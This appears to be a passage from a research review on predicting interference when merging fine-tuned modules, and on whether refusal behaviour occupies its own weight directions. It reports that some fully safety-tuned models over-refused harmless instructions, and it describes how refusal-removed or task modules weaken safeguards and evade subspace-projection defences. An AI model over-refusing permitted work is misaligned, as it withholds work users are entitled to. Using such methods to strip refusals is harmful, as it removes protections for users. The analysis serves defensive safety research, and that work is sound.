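Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measure affinity while one network trains on all the tasks. At each step they try an update of the shared weights using task $i$ alone, see how task $j$'s loss changes on the same batch of examples, and then restore the weights. With $g_i$ as the gradient of task $i$ and $\eta$ as the step size, the affinity of task $i$ onto task $j$ is

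$$Z_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\theta - \eta g_i)}{L_j(\theta)} .$$

A positive value means the update for task $i$ also lowered the loss on task $j$. Averaging over the training run gives one number for each ordered pair of tasks.

Suppose the safety loss is 1.0 with gradient $(1, 0)$, the mathematics loss is 3.0 with gradient $(-3, 3)$, and the step size is 0.01. A mathematics step raises the safety loss to about 1.03, so the affinity of mathematics onto safety is −0.03. A safety step also raises the mathematics loss by 0.03, but from 3.0, so the affinity of safety onto mathematics is only −0.01. For small steps, the affinity of task $i$ onto task $j$ is roughly $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j / L_j$, so the two affinities have the same sign and differ only because they are divided by different losses.

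Look-ahead affinity also depends on the curvature of the loss when steps are large. In the earlier two-weight example, a single task step that moved $y$ from 0 to 2 would raise the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.7, an affinity of −0.4, even though the gradients at the base are perpendicular. A more realistic step of 0.02 gives an affinity of −0.00004, so at ordinary learning rates the measure adds little information beyond the gradients.

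Fifty and colleagues prove that training with the higher-affinity companion lowers the main task's loss more, but only for one step on a convex loss and under further conditions. The gradients must have equal length, and the cosine between the main task's gradient and that of the lower-affinity companion must be at most

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{mM}{M-m} - 1 ,$$

where $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the main task's loss. They call these assumptions fairly mild. At the largest step size the proof allows, $1/M$, the cosine condition holds for every pair only if $M$ is no more than 1.125 times $m$. If $M$ is twice $m$, the cosine has to be −0.75 or lower. Neural network losses usually have a far wider range of curvature, so the case for the measure is mostly empirical.

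The evidence that affinities predict the gains from joint training is mixed. On Taskonomy, a large set of indoor scenes, Fifty and colleagues used affinities to choose which tasks to train together and cut test loss by 10.0% compared with training everything in one network. But in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) compared the affinities with the actual gains from training pairs of tasks jointly and found correlations of 0.16 for facial attributes, 0.43 for temperature records, 0.33 for molecules and 0.10 for transit demand. Their own version, which needs less computation, uses the gradient product and adds momentum, and its correlations were 0.32 to 0.47. Even a correlation of 0.47 explains less than a quarter of the variation, and these results are for joint training, which the measure was designed for.

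Ayman and colleagues got better predictions when they trained on ten groups of tasks and used the results to correct the predictions for other groups, which raised the correlations to between 0.45 and 0.84. The same method should take much less compute for merging, since a trial merge only needs to be evaluated, not trained.

Look-ahead affinity needs the gradient of one task and the loss of the other at the same weights, throughout a joint run. Measuring it therefore requires training on both datasets together, and a developer who could do that would have less reason to merge. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, train one model on all the tasks and use a first-order approximation around it to estimate the results for other combinations of tasks, instead of training a separate model for each. This saves a great deal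 of computation, but it still requires the data for every task.

### Tasks that share no examples

Both losses in the formula above use the same batch, which is natural for a dataset of faces in which every picture is labeled for every attribute. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that gradient comparisons are reliable only when tasks share examples. They studied networks that predict properties of molecules. Laboratories often test different molecules for different properties, so two tasks may have few molecules in common. The overlap between two tasks is the number of molecules with both labels divided by the number with at least one.

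Zhang and Cheng used the correlation between the measured properties as their reference for how closely two tasks are related. On a dataset of 27 drug side effects, where every drug is labelled for every side effect, gradient cosines matched this reference closely ($r = 0.94$). They then split the drugs so that the tasks shared progressively fewer of them. With more than 40% overlap, $r$ stayed above 0.65, but below 30% it fell under 0.25 and was statistically indistinguishable from noise.

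The threshold is less certain than it looks, because the reference correlation also comes from the shared molecules and gets noisier as the overlap shrinks. By their own estimate, this noise accounts for half of the decline. A set of protein-binding tasks with only about 20% average overlap still gave $r = 0.67$, which they attribute to the pairs with more overlap. Their theoretical claim that gradients from disjoint examples carry no information about how tasks relate is too strong. Two halves of a mathematics dataset share no problems, but their gradients at the base model will point in much the same direction.

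The cosine between two tasks' gradients is still confounded when the tasks use different inputs, because it reflects both the relation between the tasks and the difference between the inputs. Harmful prompts and mathematics problems are an extreme case. The two sets of inputs do not overlap, and the target answers are also very different, since refusals are short and formulaic while solutions are long and full of numbers. A cosine near zero could mean that the two behaviours are compatible, or only that the two kinds of text use different parts of the network.

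One control would be to compute a third gradient from harmless requests that are worded like the harmful ones and paired with helpful answers. If the mathematics gradient has the same cosine with this gradient as with the refusal gradient, the cosine does not measure anything specific to refusal. Look-ahead affinity onto safety is less affected by this problem because it measures how the loss on harmful prompts changes after a mathematics step, and that change matters whatever its cause.

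### What can be compared once training is over

A developer working with modules that are already trained has only the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and whatever data they can find. Measures of task affinity differ in what they compare and what they require.

| What the measure compares | Examples | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and size of the updates | Cosine, distance and length ratio of task vectors; share of sign conflicts | Weights only |
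| Subspaces | Overlap between the strongest directions in each matrix's change | Weights only |
| Activations | Distance or cosine between the two models' internal states | The same inputs for both models |
| Gradients | Distance or cosine between the two models' loss gradients | Inputs with correct answers |

A subspace measure starts from the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix's change into directions ordered by strength. If $V_s$ and $V_t$ hold the $k$ strongest input directions of the safety and task updates as columns, a common measure of overlap is

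$$\frac{1}{k}\,\big\|V_s^\top V_t\big\|_F^2 .$$

It is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. With $k = 2$, one shared direction and one perpendicular direction give 0.5.

Measures that use only weights are convenient because many people publish adapters without their training data. But these measures don't account for which inputs matter. In the two-weight example, the harm to safety came from the curvature of the safety loss along $y$, a weight that the safety module never changed, and that curvature can't be determined from either task vector.

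### Twenty-eight measures on 190 pairs

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP on 20 classification tasks, formed all 190 pairs, and merged each pair five ways, by task arithmetic, averaging, TIES, DARE and TSV. TSV makes the main directions of the two updates perpendicular before adding them. For each pair they computed 28 measures and compared them with the merged model's accuracy as a fraction of the separate models' accuracy, averaged over the two tasks. The table gives some of the correlations for one of the two CLIP models, and the last row combines all 28 measures.

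| Measure | Task arithmetic | Averaging | TSV | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector cosine | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Task vector distance | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Task vector length ratio | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Overlap of the weakest input directions | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Activation dot product | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
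| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Gradient distance | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| All 28 combined, unseen task | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The cosine between task vectors is close to useless for predicting a merge here, though it is probably the most natural measure to check. Measures of direction and size mostly stay below 0.15. The activation dot product does much better for three of the five rules but fails for the other two.

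To combine the measures, Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fit. Across both CLIP models, its correlations with merged accuracy ran from 0.45 to 0.70, so it explained between a fifth and a half of the variation. Because they fitted the sum to rank pairs, it can suggest which of two merges will go better, but it does not forecast either merge's accuracy. A developer would need that forecast to know whether refusals will stay above some minimum.

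The 28 measures are partly redundant. Seven come from the singular values of a matrix that stacks the two task vectors, either for the whole model or layer by layer. Those values depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, which other measures already cover. Dropping these seven measures slightly improved the predictions.

Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation most, by 0.15 on one CLIP model and 0.13 on the other, while leaving out the direction and size of the task vectors lowered it by about 0.01. Zhou and colleagues describe this as evidence that gradient alignment is the fundamental signal. But the cosine between the gradients, the usual measure of alignment, has correlations near zero in the table and receives less than a tenth of the weight that gradient distance does in the combined score. If two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the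 squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. The useful signal may therefore be that at least one finished model still has a large gradient, and the angle between the gradients may hardly matter.

These gradients also come from two different fine-tuned models, whereas gradient conflict is measured between two gradients at the same weights. The result therefore does not contradict the weak link between conflict and negative transfer in joint training.

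Which measures predict well depends on the merging rule. Averaging, DARE and TSV have the same five most important measures. Task arithmetic and TIES share another five, only two of which are also in the first group. The split between averaging and task arithmetic is odd because, with two modules and a single coefficient, both rules add the same vector to the base and differ only in how much they scale it. The coefficient alone therefore seems to change which measures are informative. In the combined score, the distance between task vectors has about twice as much weight for task arithmetic as for averaging, as one would expect if length matters more when the merge moves the weights further from the base.

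### Does mergeability belong to the module?

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, reach a different conclusion, that some modules merge well with almost anything. They define a module's mergeability score as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen partners:

$$S_i = \text{average over partner sets } P \text{ of } f_i\big(\text{merge of } i \text{ with } P\big) ,$$

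where $f_i$ is the score on module $i$'s task.

In one experiment, they trained hundreds of LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each on the Wikipedia page for a single question that the model had got wrong. They kept the 639 adapters that fixed their question and merged them in large random groups, mostly with KNOTS, which first expresses the adapters in common directions. Adapters survived merging more often when the base model had almost preferred the right answer. The length of the update and its largest singular value each correlated with the score at only about 0.1, so the two studies agree on weight measures.

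This finding is plausible because, if the base model is already close to the right answer, a small part of the adapter's effect is enough to correct it. The adapter can then lose most of its strength in a merge and still succeed.

Their other experiment used 81 adapters for ordinary language tasks, each at least 99% accurate alone. Tasks on which the base model was already accurate had higher scores after merging. This is partly because the score is plain accuracy, not the share of the adapter's gain that is retained. Suppose the base model scores 80% on one task and 10% on another, and both adapters reach 99%. A merge that loses all of the first adapter's gain still scores 80% on the first task, while one that keeps half of the second adapter's gain scores 54.5% on the second. The first adapter looks more mergeable even though none of its gain survives. The single-question experiment avoids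 this problem because the base model got every question wrong.

Rahamim and colleagues tested whether partners matter by merging adapters that had a perfect score with partners from high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The perfect adapters kept working with all of them. But they had perfect scores because they had already kept working with every random set of partners tried. An adapter with a score of 0.5 kept working with some sets and failed with others under the same merging rule, so its partners did matter.

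The two studies also differ in their materials, with small adapters for language models on one side and fully fine-tuned image classifiers on the other. I think the definitions explain more of the disagreement. The retention of module $i$ after a merge with module $j$ can be written as

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} ,$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how robust module $i$ is, $b_j$ is how gentle module $j$ is as a partner, and $c_{ij}$ is what is peculiar to the pair. Averaging over many partners, as Rahamim and colleagues do, leaves little except $m + a_i$, so the result will look like a property of the module. Large groups even out the partners further. Zhou and colleagues use pairs and only pairwise measures, so they cannot detect a role for the base model's knowledge. Neither study estimates all the terms, and they could both be right.

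The average over a pair of modules is a poor prediction target for safety because it can hide the loss of one behaviour. A useful predictor has to separately estimate $R_{s\leftarrow t}$, the retention of the safety module.

### A look-ahead measure for finished modules

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, make the look-ahead idea work without joint training. They take the model fine-tuned on task A and estimate how its outputs would change if someone added a fraction $\alpha$ of task B's vector:

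$$\text{predicted change} = \alpha\, J_A(\theta_A)\,\tau_B .$$

$J_A(\theta_A)$ is the Jacobian on task A's inputs, evaluated at task A's fine-tuned weights. A standard routine computes the product without building the Jacobian or merging the weights. It needs unlabelled inputs for task A but no data for task B.

Measures based on outputs can detect harm that measures based on loss gradients miss. At the end of safety training in the two-weight example, the safety loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so no gradient comparison there can reveal the coming harm. The outputs still have nonzero gradients at that point. The loss is half the sum of two squared errors, $x - 1$ and $\sqrt{0.1}\,y$, and adding the task vector $(0, 2)$ changes the second error by 0.63. This raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.63^2 = 0.2$, which matches the damage found earlier.

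On 30 ordered pairs of image tasks, with $\alpha = 0.4$, the predicted accuracy drops correlated at 0.75 with the real ones, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between task vectors. The method also identified three-quarters of the individual images whose predicted class changed. The method is less accurate over longer distances. For complete merges of all six tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging rule. Computing the response at two points on the way to the merge reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

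The same calculation fails with the Jacobian at the base model. The changes it predicted had an average cosine of 0.12 with the real ones, compared with 0.95 for the Jacobian at the fine-tuned model (both at $\alpha = 0.2$). Hidekel and Raviv traced this to the start of fine-tuning, when the direction in which B's vector changes A's outputs turned by 45 degrees within roughly the first twenty steps. Comparisons made at the base model, including gradient cosines, may therefore describe a relationship that disappears almost as soon as training begins. In early tests on language models with LoRA, measurements at the base model were again worse, though they kept some signal.

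A safety version would need only harmful prompts, the safety-tuned model and the task vector. The developer would also need to choose which outputs to follow, perhaps the probabilities of the first few words of the reply, where refusals usually begin. Hidekel and Raviv's main results are for image classifiers. Refusal may be harder because changing one word early in a reply can alter everything after it.

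### Predicting outright collapse

It may be easier to predict that a merge will fail badly than to predict how well it will work. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, call a merge destructive if it falls substantially below the base model. Their score uses only weights. At each weight they compute the variance of the modules' changes, average it to get $\bar I$, and estimate the disturbance from merging $K$ modules as

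$$c\,\sqrt{\bar I / K} ,$$

where $c$ is the merge coefficient. A threshold on this score caught five of seven destructive merges and none of fifteen harmless ones. They then fixed the threshold, predicted the outcomes of fourteen new merges, and got twelve right. Statistics based on sign conflict, the thing TIES tries to resolve, pointed the wrong way.

For two modules, the variance at a weight is a quarter of the squared difference between their changes. The score is therefore essentially the distance between the two task vectors, after rescaling them to equal length, multiplied by the coefficient. This seems to conflict with the weak results for task vector distance on the image models, probably because the two sets of models differed in how widely their training varied. Lee and colleagues included specialists whose very large amounts of further training had moved their weights much further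 than light fine-tuning would. The image models all had similar training, so their lengths were nearly the same and a measure of length could not separate the pairs.

They also tracked the score during training for a pair of specialists, one trained on Japanese web text and one on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text. Continued training at a higher learning rate improved both specialists but pushed the pair's score over the threshold, after which averaging their weights was destructive, as the score had predicted.

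Lee and colleagues tested general abilities such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning. They count a merge as harmless if it stays near the base model, which it could easily do even if it lost the entire safety module. A low score is therefore no evidence that the merged model will still refuse harmful requests.

### How little of this involves safety modules

Almost none of the evidence so far uses a module trained for safety. One exception is Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, who trained six LoRA adapters for the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, including one for safety and one for code. Zhu studied the part of a merged model's internal state that the separate modules do not explain:

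$$I = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{safety}} - h_{\text{code}} + h_{\text{base}} ,$$

where each $h$ is the state of one model on the same prompt. If the modules' effects simply add up, $I$ is zero.

Removing $I$ entirely repaired nothing in the merges that collapsed, although many researchers would treat a large $I$, or a large effect of $I$ on the output, as a sign of a bad merge. The measure of that effect on the output differed by less than 2% between merging methods whose real performance differed greatly. The damage came from each module's own effect on the base model, whereas Hidekel and Raviv's measure estimates the effect of one module on a model that already contains the other. Measures of how far the merged model's internal states had moved ranked the methods correctly, but they require building the merge first.

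Zhu also found that wrapping the same prompts in an instruction template changed the measured interference about twentyfold. Anyone applying such a measure to refusals should therefore use the chat format in which the model will run. Zhu's running example was a merge of safety and code modules, but it was measured mainly on code prompts, and the larger-scale rankings used mathematics and coding tests. These results therefore provide little information about whether refusals survive.

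Ma and colleagues came closest to testing whether a safety loss can be predicted. Before merging, they computed several measures, including sign conflict, relative length and overlap with a proposed safety subspace, and used them to predict how much more often attacks would succeed after the merge. The predictions did no better than chance on base models left out of the fit. The study had only six combinations, from three base models with two modules each, which is too few to show whether the measures work.

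Choudhary and colleagues studied a refusal module and a harm-grading module that were nearly perpendicular. Averaging them kept most of the refusals but lost most of the grading, a difference that the angle between the modules did not predict. The base model's prior ability would have predicted which behaviour survived better, since the model already refused some jailbreak prompts but could grade almost no medical ones. The modules' lengths would have predicted the same result, and one pair is not enough to separate the two explanations. A better test would merge equally long modules on several base models that differ in how often they already refuse, and record the retention of each behaviour separately.

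## Whether safety occupies its own directions in the weights

If safety occupied weight directions that task training could avoid, a developer could prevent interference without having to predict it. The hypothesis is that each layer has a small set of such directions, called the safety subspace $S$. Let $P$ be the projection onto $S$. A task module then splits into a part inside $S$ and a part outside it:

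$$\tau_t = P\tau_t + (I-P)\,\tau_t .$$

The hypothesis makes two claims:

1. Containment: adding only the outside part, $(I-P)\tau_t$, to a safe model leaves it as safe as before.
2. Specificity: the directions inside $S$ do little besides safety, so the task module still works without $P\tau_t$.

If both claims hold, the developer can delete the part of every task module that lies in the safety directions and merge the rest. This deletion gives false assurance about safety if containment fails, and it removes some of the module's task skill if specificity fails.

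### Estimating the subspace and measuring overlap

The usual estimate starts from two versions of a model that differ in safety. Subtracting one from the other gives a matrix of changes $D$ for each layer. In its singular value decomposition, $D = U\Sigma V^\top$, the columns of $V$ are the input directions and the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the change moves the layer's output. Keeping the $k$ strongest output directions, $U_k$, gives $P = U_kU_k^\top$. The overlap of a task module with the subspace is the share of its squared length that lies inside:

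$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|P\tau_t\|_F^2}{\|\tau_t\|_F^2} .$$

Suppose the safety change and the task change in one layer are

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tau_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output direction holds 9/10 of the squared length of $D$, so with $k=1$ it becomes the safety subspace. The task change has a squared length of 9, of which 1 lies in the first row, so the overlap is 11%. Projection sets the first row of the task change to zero for every input, including inputs unrelated to safety, and leaves the second row unchanged.

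An unrelated update also overlaps a little with the safety directions by chance. The expected overlap is $k/d$ for $k$ safety directions in a matrix with $d$ rows, or 0.002 for 8 directions and 4,000 rows.

The estimate of safety directions depends heavily on which two models the researchers compare. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, mainly subtract a pretrained model from its chat version, so the difference includes instruction-following as well as refusal. Ma and colleagues subtract a public copy of a chat model that has been modified to remove its refusals, which isolates refusal much better. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, look for directions along which small weight changes most alter the probabilities of safe answers, without comparing models.

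*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's activations on harmful prompts to find directions in which a layer's weights can be updated without changing its output on those prompts. It calls these directions the safety subspace, the reverse of the term's usual meaning.

### Low-rank refusal training

The case for a separate safety subspace rests mostly on small safety modules that leave other skills intact. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three finished chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, once updating all weights and once using LoRA. They used no general training data. The table gives the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and the accuracy on MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) and MATH-500, all in per cent.

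| Model | Safety training | Attacks succeeding | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | All weights | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | All weights | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | All weights | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

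LoRA made the models slightly less safe than full fine-tuning did, but it preserved nearly all of their skill. The fully fine-tuned models' MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3% are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions, so much of the apparent damage from full fine-tuning may be over-refusal rather than lost knowledge.

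Their explanation is geometric. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each safety update with those of the original weights. The largest cosines were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights and damaged general skills more.

A near-zero cosine between two LoRA adapters does not show that they learned different things, because an adapter's input directions come from the matrix $A$, which starts out random. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have cosines of at most a few hundredths. For whole adapters, *Mostly Reading* (2026) calculates that two adapters driven by identical gradients, but started from different random $A$ matrices, would have an average cosine of only about 0.0018.

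Mou and colleagues have better evidence from the model's internal states. LoRA changed those states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. This is evidence that LoRA affects behaviour selectively, whether or not safety has separate directions in the weights.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who made reasoning models safe with a rank-1 adapter, also measured how many directions the weights changed in when they used full fine-tuning instead. They used the stable rank of the weight change $M$, $\|M\|_F^2/\|M\|_2^2$, which is 1 when the change lies in a single direction and grows as it spreads across more. In most layers of their 14-billion-parameter model, it was between 40 and 100. Both the rank-1 update and the broader one taught the model to refuse, so low rank seems to be a property of the module rather than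 of safety itself.

They also tried to separate the safety update from the reasoning weights by removing the parts of the update that lay along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe, and they had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate. An update that already avoided those directions would have lost nothing. The adjusted update did better than ordinary LoRA on mathematics and science, but slightly worse on one of two coding tests. Ordinary LoRA often overlapped with the original weights only a little less than full fine-tuning did, a much smaller difference than Mou and colleagues found.

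The instruction-tuned model on which LoRA lost its advantage was a small one, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and they measured its skill on three language-understanding tests (COPA, MultiRC and CB). Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a linear model in which a safety task needs rank $r_s$ and the adapter has rank $r \ge r_s$. As a fraction of the loss from forgetting the original skill completely, the damage is at most about

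$$\frac{r-r_s}{\text{stable rank of the original skill}} .$$

With three surplus ranks, the bound limits forgetting to at most 3% for a skill of stable rank 100 but allows complete forgetting for a skill of stable rank 3. The researchers suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning and so tolerates fewer surplus ranks.

I doubt this explains the failure. The derivation assumes the two tasks use perpendicular input directions, which is close to assuming the hypothesis. It also predicts almost no damage when there is no surplus. If safety needs only rank 1, and the failed run used the paper's default rank of 1, the simplicity of the original skill should not have mattered. Mou and colleagues succeeded with larger instruction-following models, so model size or the choice of tests may matter more.

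*Safety at One Shot* (2026) adds evidence from gradients. Across several models, safety gradients lay in a low-rank subspace, and the gradient from one refusal example closely matched the average over a batch. But refusals of very different requests use much the same words, and this similarity in the target answers may be why the gradients match.

None of these studies tests a merge of independently trained modules. Mou and colleagues, like Xue and Mirzasoleiman, trained their safety adapter on top of a finished model. Their experiments therefore measure whether training the model to refuse damages its existing skills. They don't test whether merging in a task module trained elsewhere would damage the refusals.

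### Projecting task modules out of the subspace

Ma and colleagues apply the hypothesis to merging. To check their estimate, they altered Qwen2.5-7B along only the strongest safety direction. The share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy on both GSM8K and MMLU fell by only one point. This is good evidence that the direction is specific to safety, at least for refusal in that model.

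Task modules for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law each had an overlap of about 0.001 with the estimated safety directions, roughly what chance would give. The model with its refusals removed had an overlap of 0.99, but a high value was guaranteed because the estimate came from that model.

Their merging method, SubSafe-Merge, removes the overlapping part of each module before adding it:

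$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(I-P)\,f(\tau_i) .$$

Here $f$ is again the editing done by an ordinary merging rule such as TIES. The method needs no harmful data or further training. The table shows the results of merging four modules that weaken refusal into Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 20% of a fixed set of harmful prompts before merging.

| Module | Overlap | Harmful prompts answered, plain merge (%) | After projection (%) |
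|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, used for the estimate | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
| Refusals removed independently | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Trained on general instructions | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned to refuse less | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

The repair in the first row looks complete, with GSM8K accuracy still at 80%, because 99% of that module lay inside the subspace. Projection deleted nearly all of the module and returned something close to the original chat model. The module had added no new skill for projection to damage. Projection would change almost nothing in the five ordinary task modules, which have an overlap of 0.001. The useful case would be a module that adds a valuable skill and also harms safety from inside the subspace, but these merges do not include one.

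The modules in the last two rows weakened refusal from outside the estimated subspace, and projection could not repair the damage, which is direct evidence against containment. In a survey of six public models altered to refuse less, five answered between 42% and 68% of harmful prompts, and their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. Low overlap therefore does not show that a module is safe, although high overlap is still a reason to reject it.

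### Five models without a distinct subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety has its own directions, using a subspace estimated from alignment training as a whole. They fine-tuned five chat models of 1 to 7 billion weights on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest alignment directions and compared it with the part in an equal number of random directions.

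The strongest directions held about the same share of an update's squared length as random ones, for both the mathematics and the harmful updates, so neither kind of learning was concentrated there. But the part inside the strongest directions had more effect on behaviour. The table, calculated from their GSM8K accuracies and their harmfulness scores on a scale from 1 to 5, shows how much of the full update's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions.

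| Model | Mathematics gain kept, alignment directions (%) | Mathematics gain kept, random directions (%) | Added harm kept, alignment directions (%) | Added harm kept, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because any change along them has a large effect. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the directions amplified harmful learning more than mathematics. Rounding could explain some of that difference, since one point of accuracy is 9% to 14% of the mathematics gain in those models. Still, the results don't rule out a partial link to safety.

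They also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the alignment directions from the resulting update. Mathematics accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the supposed safety directions reduced skill more without improving safety. The table for this experiment seems to show results for keeping the directions rather than deleting them, because accuracy rises with the number of directions. If so, keeping the strongest half for Qwen2.5-3B preserved 33% of the mathematics gain and 42% of the added harm.

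In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a shared safety subspace anywhere in the weights. For each update, they took enough of the strongest output directions to cover a chosen share of its squared length. They then compared the sets from each pair of updates using the subspace measure from the previous section, dividing by the smaller number of directions when the sets differed in size. Two unrelated sets of 400 directions out of 4,000 would overlap by 0.1. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance. If alignment and harmful training pushed the same safety directions in opposite ways, their overlap should have been the largest, but it was not the largest in any layer of any model. The overlap between mathematics and harmful training was typically larger.

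Part of that result may come from the experiment's design. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer and more varied training. Ponkshe and colleagues also made their own safety modules by fine-tuning pretrained models on safe answers, and found that mathematics updates overlapped with these modules more than harmful updates did. But this safety tuning barely taught the models to refuse, so the modules are a poor guide to refusal directions. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's chat model scored 1.74.

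The main findings held when Ponkshe and colleagues projected single layers of one model and when they aligned another model with preference training, which rewards safer answers over worse ones. In the two models they tested for this, neither over-refusal nor a loss of general knowledge explained the changes in harmfulness.

### Narrow refusal within broader safety

These results conflict less than the titles suggest because the studies use "safety" for different things. The evidence for safety-specific directions concerns refusal in one fixed model, estimated from 1 to 8 directions. Ponkshe and colleagues estimate alignment from at least 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a matrix of width 4,096, and their alignment update also contains general instruction-following. Their method could therefore easily miss a narrow refusal direction. They accept that a given model may have directions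 that strongly control refusal, but they reject the idea of a stable subspace that carries only safety and survives further training.

A small set of directions in the weights can control refusal without containing everything refusal depends on. Suppose a model refuses when $ab > 0.5$, where $a$ is how well it recognises harm and $b$ is how strongly it turns that recognition into a refusal. The chat model has $a=b=1$. Comparing it with a copy whose $b$ is 0 gives a one-dimensional safety subspace, the $b$ direction, and moving along it switches refusal on or off. A task module that lowers $a$ by 0.6 reduces the product to 0.4, so the model stops refusing. Because the module doesn't change $b$, it has no overlap with the safety subspace, and projecting out that subspace removes nothing from the module.

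This may have happened with the fine-tuned module whose overlap was 0.001, though Ma and colleagues did not trace the cause. An estimate based on sensitivity would do better in the example, because the product depends equally on $a$ and $b$ near the chat model. But it would also cover more directions, some of which other skills may need. For instance, recognising harm in SoSBench's scientific requests takes the same technical knowledge that makes a task module useful.

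A developer can probably train a narrow safety module that does little harm to existing skills. Protecting that module from a task module is harder, because the task module can break refusal by disrupting any step it depends on. Safe LoRA and other methods that project weights using an estimated safety subspace assume that the subspace contains everything refusal depends on, and there is much less evidence for that.

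### Orthogonal updates with connected effects

Even a well-chosen subspace may not stay separate during training. Springer and colleagues consider a task gradient $g$ that starts perpendicular to the safety subspace. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H_t\,g ,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the task loss. The first term stays outside the subspace, but the second can point into it. For example, let safety depend only on $y$ and let the task loss near the start be $-x-xy$. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(-1,0)$, so training moves only $x$. At $(0.5,0)$ it is $(-1,-0.5)$, and training now moves $y$ too.

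Movement into the subspace then grows with $t^2$. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling a short training run multiplies the damage by about 16. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under conditions that include a sufficiently large push from $H_t\,g$ into the subspace. They did not measure this push in language models because doing so takes too much computation.

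Their experiments tested the overlap on seven fine-tuning datasets and two small models. With full fine-tuning, a curvature-weighted overlap mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from harmless ones. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to safety damage, which limits its usefulness for merging because many public modules are LoRA adapters.

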